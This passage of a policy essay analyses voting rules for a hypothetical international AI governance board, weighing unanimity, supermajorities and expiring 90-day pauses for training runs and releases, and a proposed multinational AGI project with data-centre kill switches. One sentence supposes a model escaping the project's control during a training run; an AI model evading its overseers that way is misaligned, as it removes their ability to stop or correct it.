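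One of their examples is an oil pool that many owners share. An owner with newer equipment than most may support joint limits on drilling and still lose the vote on how much each owner may pump. The limits help him, but the majority sets them to suit itself. A government would be in the same position if it joined an AI project to avoid a race and its partners then outvoted it on how fast to train.

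Almost any decision hurts someone, but Buchanan and Tullock argue that decisions can still pass unanimously because those who gain can pay those who lose. If a factory's smoke does more harm than it would cost to clean up, the neighbours can pay a tax that covers the factory's costs, and everyone will vote for the scheme.

The same could happen with a release. Suppose ten members each gain 3 from releasing a model and the other five each lose 4. The ten gain 30 in total and the five lose 20. If each of the ten pays 2.2, each of the five receives 4.4. The ten are then each 0.8 better off and the five each 0.4 better off, so all fifteen can vote for release. If each of the ten gained only 1.5, they could not fully compensate the five, and the veto would stop a release that would do more harm than good.

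Buchanan required the gainers to actually compensate the losers. Many economists use a weaker test, under which the gainers need only be able to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, explain that Buchanan did not think an outside expert could know what would satisfy someone. The expert can only guess, and the person's agreement is the test of that guess. An AI board could not meet this standard by publishing a study, however good, showing that the benefits of release exceeded the harms.

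### The cost of reaching agreement

A member with a veto can demand more than she would lose. In the example, the ten would have 10 left after compensating the five for their losses. If each of the five demands 7, the demands add up to 35 and the release fails, even though it could have left everyone better off. Barry warned that members could use a veto this way to extract privileges, and that worthwhile projects would suffer.

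Buchanan and Tullock accept that bargaining takes time and effort, and that this justifies lower voting thresholds. They argue that a person choosing a rule before she knows her future interests should add the harm she expects from others' decisions to the effort she expects to spend reaching decisions. She should raise the threshold only while the extra protection is worth more than the extra bargaining. If requiring 12 votes instead of 11 spares her 3 units of expected harm and adds 2 units of bargaining effort, but requiring 13 instead of 12 spares her only 2 and adds 4, she should choose 12.

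Munger and Vanberg count the value of decisions that a veto blocks as a cost of deciding, along with time and effort. If a board wrongly withholds a safe AI model because it cannot reach agreement, that cost includes what everyone loses as a result. In this framework, simple majority is just one of many practical compromises.

For Buchanan, unanimity matters most when members agree on a charter. They might all rationally accept one that lets fewer than all of them decide later. A defender of the example board could therefore say that its thresholds are legitimate if every participating government freely accepted them, but requiring 8 votes for each option would be just as legitimate on the same condition. Munger and Vanberg cite a caution from the political scientist Barry Weingast that groups disadvantaged by special protections sometimes accept them because the alternative is no agreement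 at all. A government that signed an AI charter because it feared exclusion from the project may have consented to the thresholds without thinking them fair.

The model also concerns what a group needs to take collective action. It is unclear which of an AI board's options counts as the action, because halting a training run and continuing it are both decisions the board makes together.

### Five people in a railway compartment

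Christiano (1990), in *Political Equality*, illustrates simple majority with an example from Barry. Five people share a train compartment, and some want to smoke while others would prefer that nobody did. They have to choose between letting anyone smoke and letting no one smoke, and three votes settle the matter either way.

Suppose the passengers require unanimity instead, and three of the five want to smoke. Permission to smoke gets three votes and a ban gets two, so neither passes. If there is a "no smoking" sign on the window, the two objectors win. If passengers may smoke until everyone agrees to a ban, the three smokers win, and even one smoker would win against four objectors if the other two changed their minds. The passengers cannot wait until they agree, because somebody either smokes or doesn't while they argue.

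This is the difficulty behind Barry's objection that the status quo could not win the required majority either. The passenger who benefits from the sign lacks the support that the rule demands of her opponents, but she doesn't need it because her preferred policy never has to pass a vote.

Bruenig (2013), in *Adventures in consensus*, describes a real dispute of this sort at an Occupy protest camp, where somebody proposed a smoking ban. People who favour consensus usually say that a proposal without unanimous support does not go forward. Bruenig replies that they need a "theory of the default", an account of what not going forward means, and that people will disagree about that as well. If the group needs unanimity to settle the default, it faces the same problem again.

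A non-smoker might answer that the default should be clean air, because smoke gets into other people's lungs, whereas not smoking leaves them alone. That is a good argument, but unanimity adds nothing to it, because the effects of smoke would be just as good a reason for a ban if the passengers decided by simple majority.

### Rae on refusing to change a policy

Rae (1975) generalizes the point in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*. People who disagree still have to live under some policy, and whichever it is, at least one of them will reject it. A universal right of consent would mean that nobody had to live under a policy they reject, so Rae concludes that such a right is logically impossible.

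Compromise does not get around this. The passengers might agree on smoking for ten minutes an hour, and an AI board might agree on restricted release. But Rae points out that a compromise is one more option and excludes the others like any other option does. If all 15 members accept restricted release, nobody has been overruled. If one of them refuses, the board again needs a default. (Rae thinks Buchanan and Tullock go wrong here, by supposing that mutually exclusive options would rule out compromise and make every gain someone else's loss.)

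Rae also distinguishes between consensus schemes by what happens when people disagree, which matters for AI. Under the usual scheme, existing policy stays in force. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who wanted near-unanimous agreement on taxes, proposed a different scheme. As Rae reads it, spending requires unanimity to continue as well as to increase, so an existing programme lapses if its opponents withdraw their consent.

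Applied to AI, Wicksell's scheme would be a stricter version of the example board's rule, requiring fresh agreement for every period of training. The board's defenders can therefore cite it as a theoretical precedent for protecting one option whether or not it is in force, but not as evidence that such a rule works. The scheme also shows that somebody has to choose the protected option before any vote. A contribution to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015) gives the most general form of this choice, in which every act is forbidden until everyone agrees to allow it. An objector will say that a charter written this way already favors pausing.

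Unanimity also protects whatever people happen to own. Rae remarks that it would entitle him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat, if he wished, rather than help feed someone's sick child. Tullock (1975) replies in *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"* that most redistribution in modern welfare states moves money within the middle class, with relatively little going from rich to poor. If he is right, majority rule doesn't reliably ensure that the child is fed either. Rae can accept this, because he needs to show only that unanimity imposes outcomes too, not that majorities are generous.

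Munger and Vanberg take seriously the charges that unanimity treats options unequally and that it treats people unequally, but they ask what standard the critics are using. Anyone who says that the status quo is illegitimate, or that a change would be legitimate without unanimous consent, must have some standard other than agreement. Buchanan doubted that such a standard existed and asked what entitled social scientists to impose their own values.

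His doubt does little to support the status quo. If agreement is the only standard, a policy that lacks agreement has no better claim than its rivals, even if it came first. According to a 2013 essay in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters*, Buchanan started his analysis from the status quo but gave it no moral weight. On that reading, he offers no reason to keep a model unreleased just because it is unreleased now.

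### Who gains when the board cannot agree

Liberty Fund's *Leoni on Voting and the Market* reports that the economist Anthony Downs shared Neal Riemer's complaint that a blocking minority's votes carry extra weight. A defender of high thresholds can answer that the power to block is weaker than the power to act. A minority of legislators who can stop a tax cannot use their veto to impose one or to get anything else new.

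When a policy continues by default, blocking a change has the same effect as voting to keep the policy. Suppose an AI training run is under way, and a fifteen-member board needs unanimity to pause it. One member works for a company that earns 5 from the run, and each of the other fourteen loses 1 from it. She can keep the run going alone. The others could pay her 6 to agree to a pause and still be 8 better off in total, but then the people who felt endangered would have paid the person who profited from endangering them. If the run had needed everyone's consent to continue, she would have had to pay the others at least 14, which is more than the 5 at stake for her, so the run would have paused without the others paying anything.

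A threshold of 11 for pausing has the same fault on a smaller scale, since five members with a financial stake in a training run can block a pause. A project's managers would also have reason to begin training before the charter took effect, because the rule would protect whatever they had started. The example board avoids this by letting any five members pause. Critics of unanimity therefore have an argument for making pauses easier to adopt, at least compared with a rule that protects both running and stopped projects.

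The same criticism applies to the example board when a finished model is waiting for release. The five who withhold it may represent people whom criminals could use the model to attack, or companies whose products the model would replace. Patients who need a drug that the model could help find cannot veto that decision, and most have no vote.

Even if members can pay one another, the charter's default determines who bears the loss from release. In the earlier example, release was worth 30 in total to ten members and cost the other five 20 in total. The model is released under either default. If it stays unreleased until all agree, the five each end up 0.4 better off after the ten pay them. If it is released unless all agree to withhold it, the five would have to offer the ten more than 30 to stop the release. Stopping it is worth only 20 to them, so they don't, and each loses 4.

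Vetoes also attract outside interference. Rae quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning about a country that needs peace while its ally wants the war to continue. If making peace requires more than a majority, the ally can more easily bribe enough people to prevent it. Under unanimity, an outside company that wanted training to continue would have to win over only one member. On the example board, the company would need 11 members, while a foreign rival that wanted to stop the project would need five.

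### McGann on protecting minorities

People often defend high thresholds as a protection for minorities. The political scientist Anthony McGann, whom Munger and Vanberg quote among the critics, argues that simple majority rule protects them better. A high threshold protects a minority that likes the status quo, but it makes change harder for a minority that suffers under it.

Suppose changing any policy takes 11 of 15 votes. A member who finds the present policy unbearable needs ten allies to change it, but under simple majority she would need only seven. If she does not know what the policy will be or which side she will be on, and wants to make her worst-case position as good as possible, she should prefer simple majority, because it leaves the fewest outcomes that she and her allies could not overturn.

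High thresholds meant to protect minorities can also take away a small group's bargaining power. Suppose the board has blocs of six, five and four members and has to agree on how to share computing time. Under simple majority, any two blocs can pass a plan, so the bloc of four can always offer one of the others better terms than it is getting. If a plan needs 11 votes, only the blocs of six and five can pass one together, and the bloc of four can no longer help pass a plan or block one. The higher threshold gives the bloc of five a veto at the smaller bloc's expense.

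This works when a board has many issues to trade over and its coalitions shift. A vote on whether to pause one training run has only two outcomes, so members have little to bargain over unless they link it to another issue. For example, four members who fear a catastrophe might give up their share of computing time in return for votes to pause. They could not make that trade if eight others always voted together, because a fixed majority does not need anyone else's votes.

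The example board also differs from what McGann usually criticizes, because it makes an unwanted training run easier to end than an unwanted pause. Someone who wants to improve her worst position would still choose simple majority unless an unwanted run would be much worse for her than an unwanted pause. McGann's argument is compatible with the defender's claim that the harms are unequal, but the defender still has to show that they are.

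### Can anyone pay for death or lost power?

The chimney in Buchanan and Tullock's example damages property, which money can compensate for, but no sum could compensate for some of the harms people fear from AI. A person might accept $10,000 to bear one extra chance in 1,000 of dying. At that rate, they would accept certain death for $10 million, but hardly anybody would. The compensation people require rises faster than the risk, and at some point no sum is enough.

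Compensation can work for small risks if the payment comes before the harm, much as workers accept dangerous jobs for higher wages. A promise to pay afterwards is useless to someone who has died, although it may help her family. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive the money, so only benefits that people had already enjoyed would count as compensation.

Suppose one of 15 governments would not accept any sum of money for a one-in-a-million chance of its citizens' deaths. Under unanimity, it could stop the project for good. Someone who believes strictly in consent will say this is what a veto is for. But the same government could stop most other large undertakings on the same grounds, including a pause that delayed a medicine some of its citizens needed.

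Compensation for lost political control has a different weakness. A small country might let a larger one gain a decisive lead in AI in exchange for yearly payments. If the smaller country then lost the power it feared losing, it could no longer insist on the payments, and they would continue only while the larger country chose to make them. A share of control would be better compensation than money in this case, because it would reduce the loss of power. The smaller country might receive votes on how the model is used, for example, or a copy of the model on its own computers.

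Poverty creates a further problem, because the default can then decide whether a model is released as well as who pays. Imagine a country whose people would want $50 billion to accept the risks of a release but could raise only $2 billion to prevent it. The release is worth $10 billion to the project's members. If the country has a veto, the project cannot afford to buy its consent, and the model stays unreleased. If there is no veto, the country cannot afford to buy the project off, and the release goes ahead.

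Buchanan and Tullock seem to rule this case out. They write that if residents really suffer from the smoke, they can join together and buy the factory, and that if no compensation scheme is possible even when organising one costs nothing, the harm is only apparent. By that test, the poor country's people would suffer no real harm from the release, because they could not outbid those who wanted it. Rae calls the chimney argument analytically incorrect. The example gives a reason to agree with him, whatever his grounds, because what people can afford to offer is a bad measure of what they stand to lose.

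### Exposure to a risk and denial of a benefit

The defender might say that these problems all support making pauses easier to approve than deployments. If money cannot make up for death or subjection, the people who face them should have to agree first, whereas people who merely miss out on a benefit have no such claim. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate, but a patient cannot normally force a surgeon to operate on her. On this view, releasing a dangerous model is like operating because it does something to people, while withholding one leaves them as they were.

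This would give the defender the unequal treatment that unanimity alone could not, and it would apply to training already under way. If a run endangers outsiders, it does so every day it continues, so on this view the project needs their consent to continue as well as to begin.

The claim needs limits, however, because nearly everything exposes somebody to some risk. Rae notes that if a society has more than 1,000 citizens, and each independently has more than a 1 percent chance of being harmed, the chance that nobody is harmed is close to zero. With 1,000 people and a 1 percent chance, it is about one in 23,000. A society that asked permission for every risk would have no roads or power stations. Most people accept ordinary risks because they benefit from a system in which others take them too. A defender of the claim could argue that the risks of advanced AI are too large for this reasoning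 to apply, or that the benefits go mostly to people other than those who bear the risks, though either might be true of some models and not others.

People also can't always avoid the risk by leaving. Munger and Vanberg observe that any voting rule is less worrying when exit is easy. But if a government withdraws from an AI project, its citizens will still live in a world where the project's model is available. If the project depends on that government's chip factories, its threat to leave amounts to a veto, regardless of the charter. Rae describes similar alliances, where consensus is self-enforcing because any member's departure would deny the rest the benefits of cooperation. Countries with nothing the project needs lack this protection and may be the most exposed.

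The comparison with surgery also depends on who is withholding the benefit. A company that doesn't release its model declines to help, but others remain free to build something similar. A government that runs the only lawful project and forbids all others also stops patients from getting help elsewhere. Those patients can complain of interference, much as people exposed to a risk can. Rosebury, in *The Moral Weight of a Democratic Majority*, bases the moral weight of majorities on the equal moral standing of every citizen, including those in the majority. On this view, the votes of ten members who speak for such patients have moral weight, which counts against letting five others block them.

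Even a strong claim to consent does not support a threshold of 5. Suppose a release would endanger the people of four member countries and nobody else. If all four object, the vote is 11–4 and the model is released without their consent. Yet five unexposed members could block the release for commercial reasons. A rule based on consent would give a veto to each of the four endangered countries and to no one else, so it would give up anonymity. If a release endangered all 15 countries, each would have a veto, and proceeding would take 15 votes.

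A defender who accepts 11 votes as a compromise can argue, as Buchanan and Tullock would, that bargaining with fifteen separate veto-holders takes too much time and effort. But that argument allows the board to proceed without the consent of endangered people when their consent is too hard to get, and anyone who thinks those people have a right to refuse will reject it.

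## Rights, caution and irreversibility as reasons for favouring a pause

Consent would justify a veto for the people whom a model endangers, but not for any five members of a board. A defender of the example board therefore needs other reasons for making a pause easier to adopt. Przeworski sorts the possible reasons into three kinds. An option may deserve protection because somebody has a right to it, because somebody already knows it is correct, or because wrongly rejecting it would be worse than wrongly adopting it.

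Goodin and List place the burden of justification on advocates of unequal treatment, and that burden also falls on anyone who wants to make proceeding easier. If neither side can meet it, the board should treat both options alike, for instance by using simple majority. The lack of proof that the model is safe is a reason for members to vote against release, but a defender of the rule still has to explain why five such votes should be enough.

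### Rights, knowledge and unequal mistakes

Przeworski's example of a protected right is property, which some liberals would not let a simple majority override. In a dispute about AI, a developer can claim a right to use its own computers and models, and people whom a model might harm can claim a right not to be put in danger.

The example board protects such rights no more reliably than a right to refuse consent, because 11 members can override either. A charter could do better by banning certain releases outright or letting a court stop them. Przeworski adds, citing McGann, that countries with a single legislative chamber, no outside veto and no constitutional review, such as Sweden, do not seem more prone to violating rights. This is weak evidence, since such countries may differ from others in many ways, but it does not support the idea that making decisions harder to pass protects rights.

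If experts know a model is dangerous, the board hardly needs a vote. The charter could make a failed test halt the project automatically, or give the veto to a technical panel. The example board gives the veto to any five members, whatever they know, even against experts who say the model is safe. Expertise would justify this rule if members who vote to pause were usually better informed than those who vote to proceed. Somebody would have to check that against past votes.

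A more promising reason is that one kind of mistake may be worse than the other, and the loss-ratio formula converts that difference into a voting threshold. Przeworski also suggests that a group that dislikes risk might favour a known state of the world over an innovation. This argument fits withholding a new model better than halting a training run, because if the project stops while its rivals continue, nobody knows what the world will look like when the project resumes.

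### What the presumption of innocence would justify

The usual example of an acceptable bias is the criminal trial's rule favouring acquittal, which Przeworski relies on, as do Goodin and List. A wrongful conviction is a harm the state itself does to an innocent person, whereas any further harm after a guilty person is acquitted comes mostly from what that person does next. Anyone might face a false charge, so people who accept the rule don't know that it will work against them. Jurors have no stake in the result, and they serve for a single case.

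An AI board shares few of these features. Its members return for every vote, often know which side they will be on, and may represent governments that gain or lose from the result.

It is also unclear who corresponds to the accused in the comparison with a criminal trial. The presumption favours a pause if it protects the public, whom a release might harm, but favours proceeding if it protects the developer, whom the board wants to stop before anyone has shown that its model does harm. Goodin and List note that libertarians want a presumption of the second kind, in favour of letting people do as they please. The developer's claim is weaker than a defendant's because a delay is not a punishment, but so is the public's, because exposure to a risk is not a punishment either.

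The jury's voting rule is less lopsided than the comparison suggests. Goodin and List describe it as making conviction harder than acquittal, but in England at least ten of twelve jurors must agree on either verdict. If three jurors hold out against a conviction, the judge discharges the jury without an acquittal, and the prosecution can ask for a new trial. The presumption of innocence works through the standard of proof, since each juror should vote "guilty" only if sure, and through the rule that the court cannot punish anyone without a jury's conviction.

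An AI board that copied this arrangement would need 11 votes to release a model and 11 to withhold it permanently. After a 10–5 vote for release, the model would stay unreleased while a different panel heard the evidence. On the example board, by contrast, the same five people can block the release at every vote.

The board could also borrow only the standard of proof from trials, by telling members to vote for release only if they are sure the model is safe and then deciding by simple majority. Members might interpret "sure" differently or ignore the instruction, whereas they can't ignore a voting threshold. But a defender who prefers a threshold for that reason is making a claim about how members behave, which the comparison with trials doesn't prove.

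### Why waiting can be worth paying for

AI developers can often learn a good deal by testing a model for another few months, whereas a court rarely learns much by postponing a trial, since witnesses forget and evidence disappears. This difference allows another argument for a pause, which economists first developed for decisions about land.

The classic source is *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), and its model is easiest to follow as restated in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997). An owner can develop a tract of land now or leave it alone. Development is permanent. If she leaves the land alone, she learns at the start of the next period what development and preservation are worth, and chooses again.

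Let B₁ be the benefit in the first period and B₂ the benefit in the second, which depends on something she does not yet know, θ. A 1 stands for developed land and a 0 for undeveloped land, and E means the average over the possible values of θ. Her two plans are worth

- develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]
- wait: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

Only the second plan lets her choose after she has learned θ. If she ignored this, she would value waiting at B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}, where the second term is the better of the two averages. This is never higher than the true value of waiting, and it is lower whenever the new information could change her choice. Fisher calls the difference "option value". It does not depend on a dislike of risk, so even an owner who cares only about averages should be willing to pay for the chance to wait.

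Releasing a model resembles developing the land, especially if people can download copies that nobody can recall. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of being safe and a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Releasing it brings a gain of 20 if it is safe and a loss of 50 if it isn't. Waiting 90 days brings a loss of 4 and reveals whether the model is safe.

- Release now: 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6.
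- Wait, then release only if safe: 0.8 × 20 − 4 = 12.
- Never release: 0.

A board that had to make a final decision today should release the model. If it can test the model first, waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10, so it should wait as long as the delay itself loses less than 10.

The size of the gain doesn't affect that limit, because the project gets the gain from a safe model under either plan. It does affect whether the project should go ahead. If a safe model were worth only 10 and waiting meant a loss of 9, waiting would be worth −1, which is better than releasing now, at −2, but worse than dropping the model.

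### When a pause is permanent or teaches little

The example assumes that the board learns everything it needs to know within 90 days. Fisher says that waiting has option value only because the decision-maker learns something and is free to act on it. If the tests are weaker, or the project can partly undo the release, the largest loss worth accepting for the sake of waiting falls quickly.

| What happens | Waiting beats immediate release if it costs less than |
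|---|---|
| Tests reveal every danger | 10 |
| Tests catch half of dangerous models | 5 |
| Tests catch half of dangerous models and wrongly reject one safe model in ten | 3.4 |
| Tests reveal nothing | 0 |
| Tests reveal every danger, but the project could withdraw a dangerous model after losing only 15 | 3 |

At a cost of 4, waiting is worthwhile only in the first two cases. The last row matters because many releases are partly reversible. For example, a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on whether the effects would fade by themselves and whether people could reverse them. It also warns that delay can gradually reduce benefits or miss an opportunity altogether.

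The board can learn some things about a model only when people use it. Laboratory tests may not reveal how a million strangers will misuse the model, and in that case the board could learn more from a restricted release to a few thousand people than from a pause.

A pause can also cause permanent harm, for instance if patients die waiting for a treatment. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in some sense because time runs in one direction. Defenders of making pauses easier to vote for therefore need to argue that a release closes off choices that a pause leaves open, not just that a release is irreversible.

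A pause can also close off choices. A project that loses its lead to a less careful rival may never again be able to influence how others build such systems. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of this during the 90 days, and the loss would be 60. That adds 6 to the expected loss from waiting and brings the total to 10, which cancels the whole advantage. Similarly, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes in relation to cost-benefit analysis that spending on a policy can be as irreversible as the damage the policy is meant to prevent. This can happen when the money buys equipment with only one use, such as fishing boats.

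The option-value argument supports pausing training less clearly than it supports delaying release. If the board lets a run continue for another week, it can usually still stop it afterwards, so continuing leaves both options available, just as pausing does. The argument favours halting the run only if something irreversible could happen during that week, such as the model being stolen or escaping the project's control.

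### Why the value of waiting does not settle the threshold

If all 15 members accept the numbers in the example, they will vote 15–0 to wait, and the model will stay unreleased under simple majority, the example board's rule or any other voting threshold. The argument therefore gives each member a reason to vote for a pause, but no reason to let five members impose one on the other ten.

The example board's rule changes the result only when 8, 9 or 10 members vote to proceed. The defender must therefore argue that a majority voting this way has probably undervalued waiting. The size of the possible harm cannot establish this, because members who compared a cost of 4 with an expected loss of 10 have already taken it into account.

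One common reason to expect a majority to undervalue waiting is that other people bear much of the risk. Suppose members and the people they represent would suffer only 10 of the loss of 50, and outsiders the other 40. Their share of the expected loss is then 2. If they would bear the whole cost of waiting, which is 4, they will prefer to release the model at once, although waiting would be better overall.

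But five members with the same interests will also vote for release. Making a pause easier to pass helps outsiders only if at least five members represent them or care about them. The charter could deal with the problem more directly by giving seats to the people at risk.

The other reason is competition. Suppose a pause costs the project 12, of which 4 is the real cost of delay and 8 is business lost to a rival. The rival gains that 8, so the cost to the world is still 4. The project compares 12 with an expected harm of 10 and releases the model, although the world would be better off if it waited. But competition also makes a pause less useful. If the rival releases an equally dangerous system during the 90 days, one project's caution prevents little harm.

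A premise of this kind can justify an unequal rule. Goodin and List mention economists who want central bankers to decide by supermajority so that short-term temptations do not draw them away from long-term goals. Those temptations are familiar in central banking, and people can check whether they have affected past decisions. Someone who proposes a supermajority rule for AI deployment needs comparable evidence that decision-makers tend to act too hastily.

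### Do majorities wait long enough?

A person deciding alone never loses by having the option to learn more, since she can ignore what she learns, but a member of a group can lose because the other members may use the new information to outvote her. *Environmental Preservation and Majority Decisions* (Gersbach, 1993) shows that the value of waiting can therefore be negative for a majority of voters, or even for all of them. In some cases the majority then chooses irreversible development.

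Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, find a similar problem when a large electorate votes repeatedly on whether to take a step it cannot undo. Voters who expect others to take the step soon anyway see little point in holding out. Everyone may then vote according to short-term interests, and the irreversible option can win quickly even when all of them would be better off never choosing it. A high enough threshold prevents this by delaying the step long enough to make holding out worthwhile. They also find that setting the threshold too low can do far more harm than setting it too high.

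Their formula allows a rough comparison with the example board. Suppose that in each period the share of voters who would gain from the irreversible step in the short run is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Suppose also that each period counts δ times as much as the one before it. The best threshold, as a share x of the votes, then solves

x − ½ = δx²/2.

If δ is 0.5, the threshold is about 59 percent, or 9 votes on a board of 15. If δ is 0.8, it is about 69 percent, or 11 votes, and if δ is 0.9, it is about 76 percent, or 12 votes. For people who care a good deal about the future, this supports requiring 11 votes to release a model that nobody can recall, but it doesn't support letting five members halt a training run that the board could stop later.

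Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, reach a slightly lower figure with two periods instead of an endless series. Where a simple majority would be best for a single final vote, adding the option to wait raises the best threshold to between about 64 and 67 percent, or roughly ten votes on a board of 15. One reason is that members tend to approve the best projects at once, so those that return for a second vote are worse than average and should face a higher threshold.

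Experiments also suggest that majorities decide hastily. In a laboratory experiment by Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2025), *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups*, people gathered evidence bit by bit before deciding. Groups that used majority rule decided faster and less accurately, and participants did better overall under unanimity. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, a theoretical study by Chan, Suen and colleagues (2018), found that impatient members have more influence under majority rule than under stricter rules. These results concern how many people must agree before a group stops looking for evidence, so they support making both final answers harder to reach rather than making one answer easier. Chan and colleagues also found that committees with balanced preferences would rather let a moderate chairman decide when to stop than require unanimity.

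High thresholds can also make people less cautious. Messner and Polborn show that members may approve a good project now if they fear it will fail in a later vote. Suppose that in each of two periods, a release would give each member either a gain of 8 or a loss of 2, with equal probability. Each member's result is independent of her colleagues' results and of her own result in the other period. Nobody can undo the release. A member who would lose 2 this period expects to gain 3 next period, so releasing now is worth 1 to her.

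For a member who would lose from a release this period, a second vote next period is worth about 2.0 under simple majority, so she votes to wait. If a release takes 11 votes, the board will probably block it next time even if she wants it, so the second vote is worth only about 0.3 and she votes to release now. Members who would gain immediately want to release now under either rule. If eight members would lose this period and seven would gain, the board waits under simple majority but releases the model 15–0 when the threshold is 11.

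Other models suggest that a majority may already be too cautious. Messner and Polborn describe a 1991 result by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik, adapted here to the board. Suppose five members know they would each gain 5 from a release. Of the other ten, four would gain 5 and six would lose 5, but nobody knows which. Each of the ten expects to lose 1, so the release fails 5–10. If the board had tried it, nine members would have gained and voted to keep it. Waiting doesn't help, because in this case the board can find out who gains only by releasing.

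Bruno Strulovici's 2010 model, which Messner and Polborn also summarise, is closer to a training run. In the model, a group learns about a risky project only while the project runs, and can stop it at any time. He finds that the group always stops earlier than would be best for its members in total. Requiring unanimity may increase or reduce experimentation.

The premise about majorities is therefore plausible when a release is irreversible and testing can settle the question. It is doubtful when the board learns by continuing and can stop later. None of these models describes an AI board, and most concern voters who are finding out what suits them, not whether a machine is safe.

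### Pauses that expire after 90 days

If a pause is valuable because it gives the board time to learn something, the charter could limit the pause to the time the board needs. For example, five votes could pause the project for 90 days, and renewing the pause could take eight.

| Votes to pause | First 90 days | Afterwards, if nobody changes sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Proceed | Proceed |
| 5 to 7 | Pause | Proceed |
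| 8 to 15 | Pause | Pause |

In the worked example, this keeps the whole benefit of waiting. Five cautious members can hold back the model until the tests are finished, and the loss from the delay is 4. But the example board's rule lets them hold it back for as long as they like. At the same rate, the loss would reach 10 after 225 days, when even a perfect test would no longer have been worth the wait.

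The five also have to persuade three colleagues before day 90, so they have a reason to spend the time on tests that might change minds. The other ten have the opposite incentive, because the pause ends by itself. They could refuse to give the testers staff or computers and wait, so the charter would have to guarantee the testers access to the model.

A pause that expires also reduces the incentive to rush. A member who expects a simple majority to decide in three months has less reason to push a release through today than one who fears a permanent veto.

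For 90 days, though, five members can still override ten, and five who wanted to proceed would have no matching power. The defender can reply that the board can usually end a short pause more easily than it can undo a release, so the pause protects the majority's ability to decide later. This reply is much weaker when the 90 days are decisive. If a model could help contain an epidemic, a three-month delay might destroy most of its value.

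Absences can change what happens on day 90. Suppose two members stay away, seven vote to renew the pause and six vote to proceed. Neither side has eight votes. If the pause lapses, a stopped training run starts again. Depending on the charter, a finished model might remain unreleased or be released without the support of eight members. It would be safer to let training resume automatically but require eight votes for any release.

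Moldovanu and Rosar study another way of keeping a question open, in which either option becomes final if it wins by a large enough margin. Otherwise, the reversible option stays in force and everyone votes again in the next period. Nigel Farage, a leading campaigner for Britain to leave the European Union, expected something similar before the 2016 referendum, saying that a 52–48 vote to remain would be unfinished business but that two thirds to one third would end it. In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, the rule avoids especially bad results even if the threshold isn't chosen precisely. If an AI board required 11 votes either to release a model or to withhold it permanently, five members could hold it back through one vote after another. This arrangement gives them more power than a pause with a fixed end.

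Repeated motions could get around the 90-day limit, just as they could get around the two-week limit on the halt described earlier. In the worked example, two pauses would cause a loss of 8, which is still less than the expected harm, but three would cause a loss of 12.

If a second pause of the same project were banned, the five could still pause the next version of a model by calling it a new project. Allowing a new pause only when there is new evidence leads to a dispute over what counts as new. If eight members decide, the majority can refuse every request, and if an outside official decides, that official effectively controls the pause.

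Members may not need to use the power to benefit from it. US senators once had to hold the floor with long speeches to obstruct business, but according to a review of research from the University of Chicago, the threat of obstruction is now enough to affect what Senate leaders do. Five board members could likewise demand concessions in return for not calling a pause. Bad rules of this sort may also last. *Deciding When to Decide* (Anesi and Safronov, 2023) shows that rules about when to end a debate can keep good proposals from reaching a final vote, and that committees may keep such rules even when they are inefficient.

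A better limit would count supporters instead of motions. Each pause would need five supporters, and each member could support only one 90-day pause a year. A minority on a board of 15 has at most seven members, so after one pause at most two of them could support another that year, and they would need help from the majority to start it. The drawback is that if a second, unrelated danger appeared in the same year, the members who had already acted would need eight votes to stop it.

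## Who could stop and who could start AI work under current proposals

Published plans for governing advanced AI rarely set one vote count for pausing and another for proceeding. More often they give a particular government, official or company the power to stop work. The outcome then depends on who holds that power and whether anyone can overrule them, rather than on how many members vote each way.

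### A project in which the US holds 52 percent of the votes

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a joint project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries would vote in proportion to their investment, and the US would hold 52 percent of the votes. The proposal is tentative, and its author expects many details to be wrong.

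Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, so the US could make them alone. Two thirds would be needed for major decisions, including when to deploy a model and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it). Halting training is not listed as a major decision, so the US could halt or continue a run whatever the other members wanted. If nobody called a vote, the run would presumably continue.

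Deploying a finished model, by contrast, would require two thirds of the votes. The US could block deployment alone, and so could the other members if they voted together. The main proposal also requires two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) to agree, so any four founders could block a deployment. The draft treaty text in the appendix omits this second condition.

Without that condition, the US might be able to deploy a model alone. Companies could buy up to 23 percent of the shares but would get no votes. If they bought all 23 percent and the project counted only voting shares, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or about 67.5 percent of the vote, which is just over two thirds. Vermeule warns that "a majority" means little until one knows what it is a majority of, and his warning applies here to two thirds as well.

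The treaty text is also unclear about what vote is needed to withdraw a model. It lists "when to deploy a model" as a major decision but does not mention withdrawing one. On a literal reading, deploying a model takes two thirds of the votes and withdrawing it takes only a simple majority, which makes pausing easier. But the main proposal refers more broadly to "deployment decisions", and if these include withdrawals, a little over a third of the votes could block a withdrawal and keep a dangerous model in use.

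Some of the power to stop work lies outside the voting rules, because the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. Forethought proposes the switches as protection against the US taking full control of the data centres after creating AGI. If one government could use a switch alone, New Zealand could shut down a run that every other member wanted to continue. Restarting the machines would presumably be an ordinary decision, so the US could order it, but New Zealand could then shut them down again.

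### A veto each for the US and China

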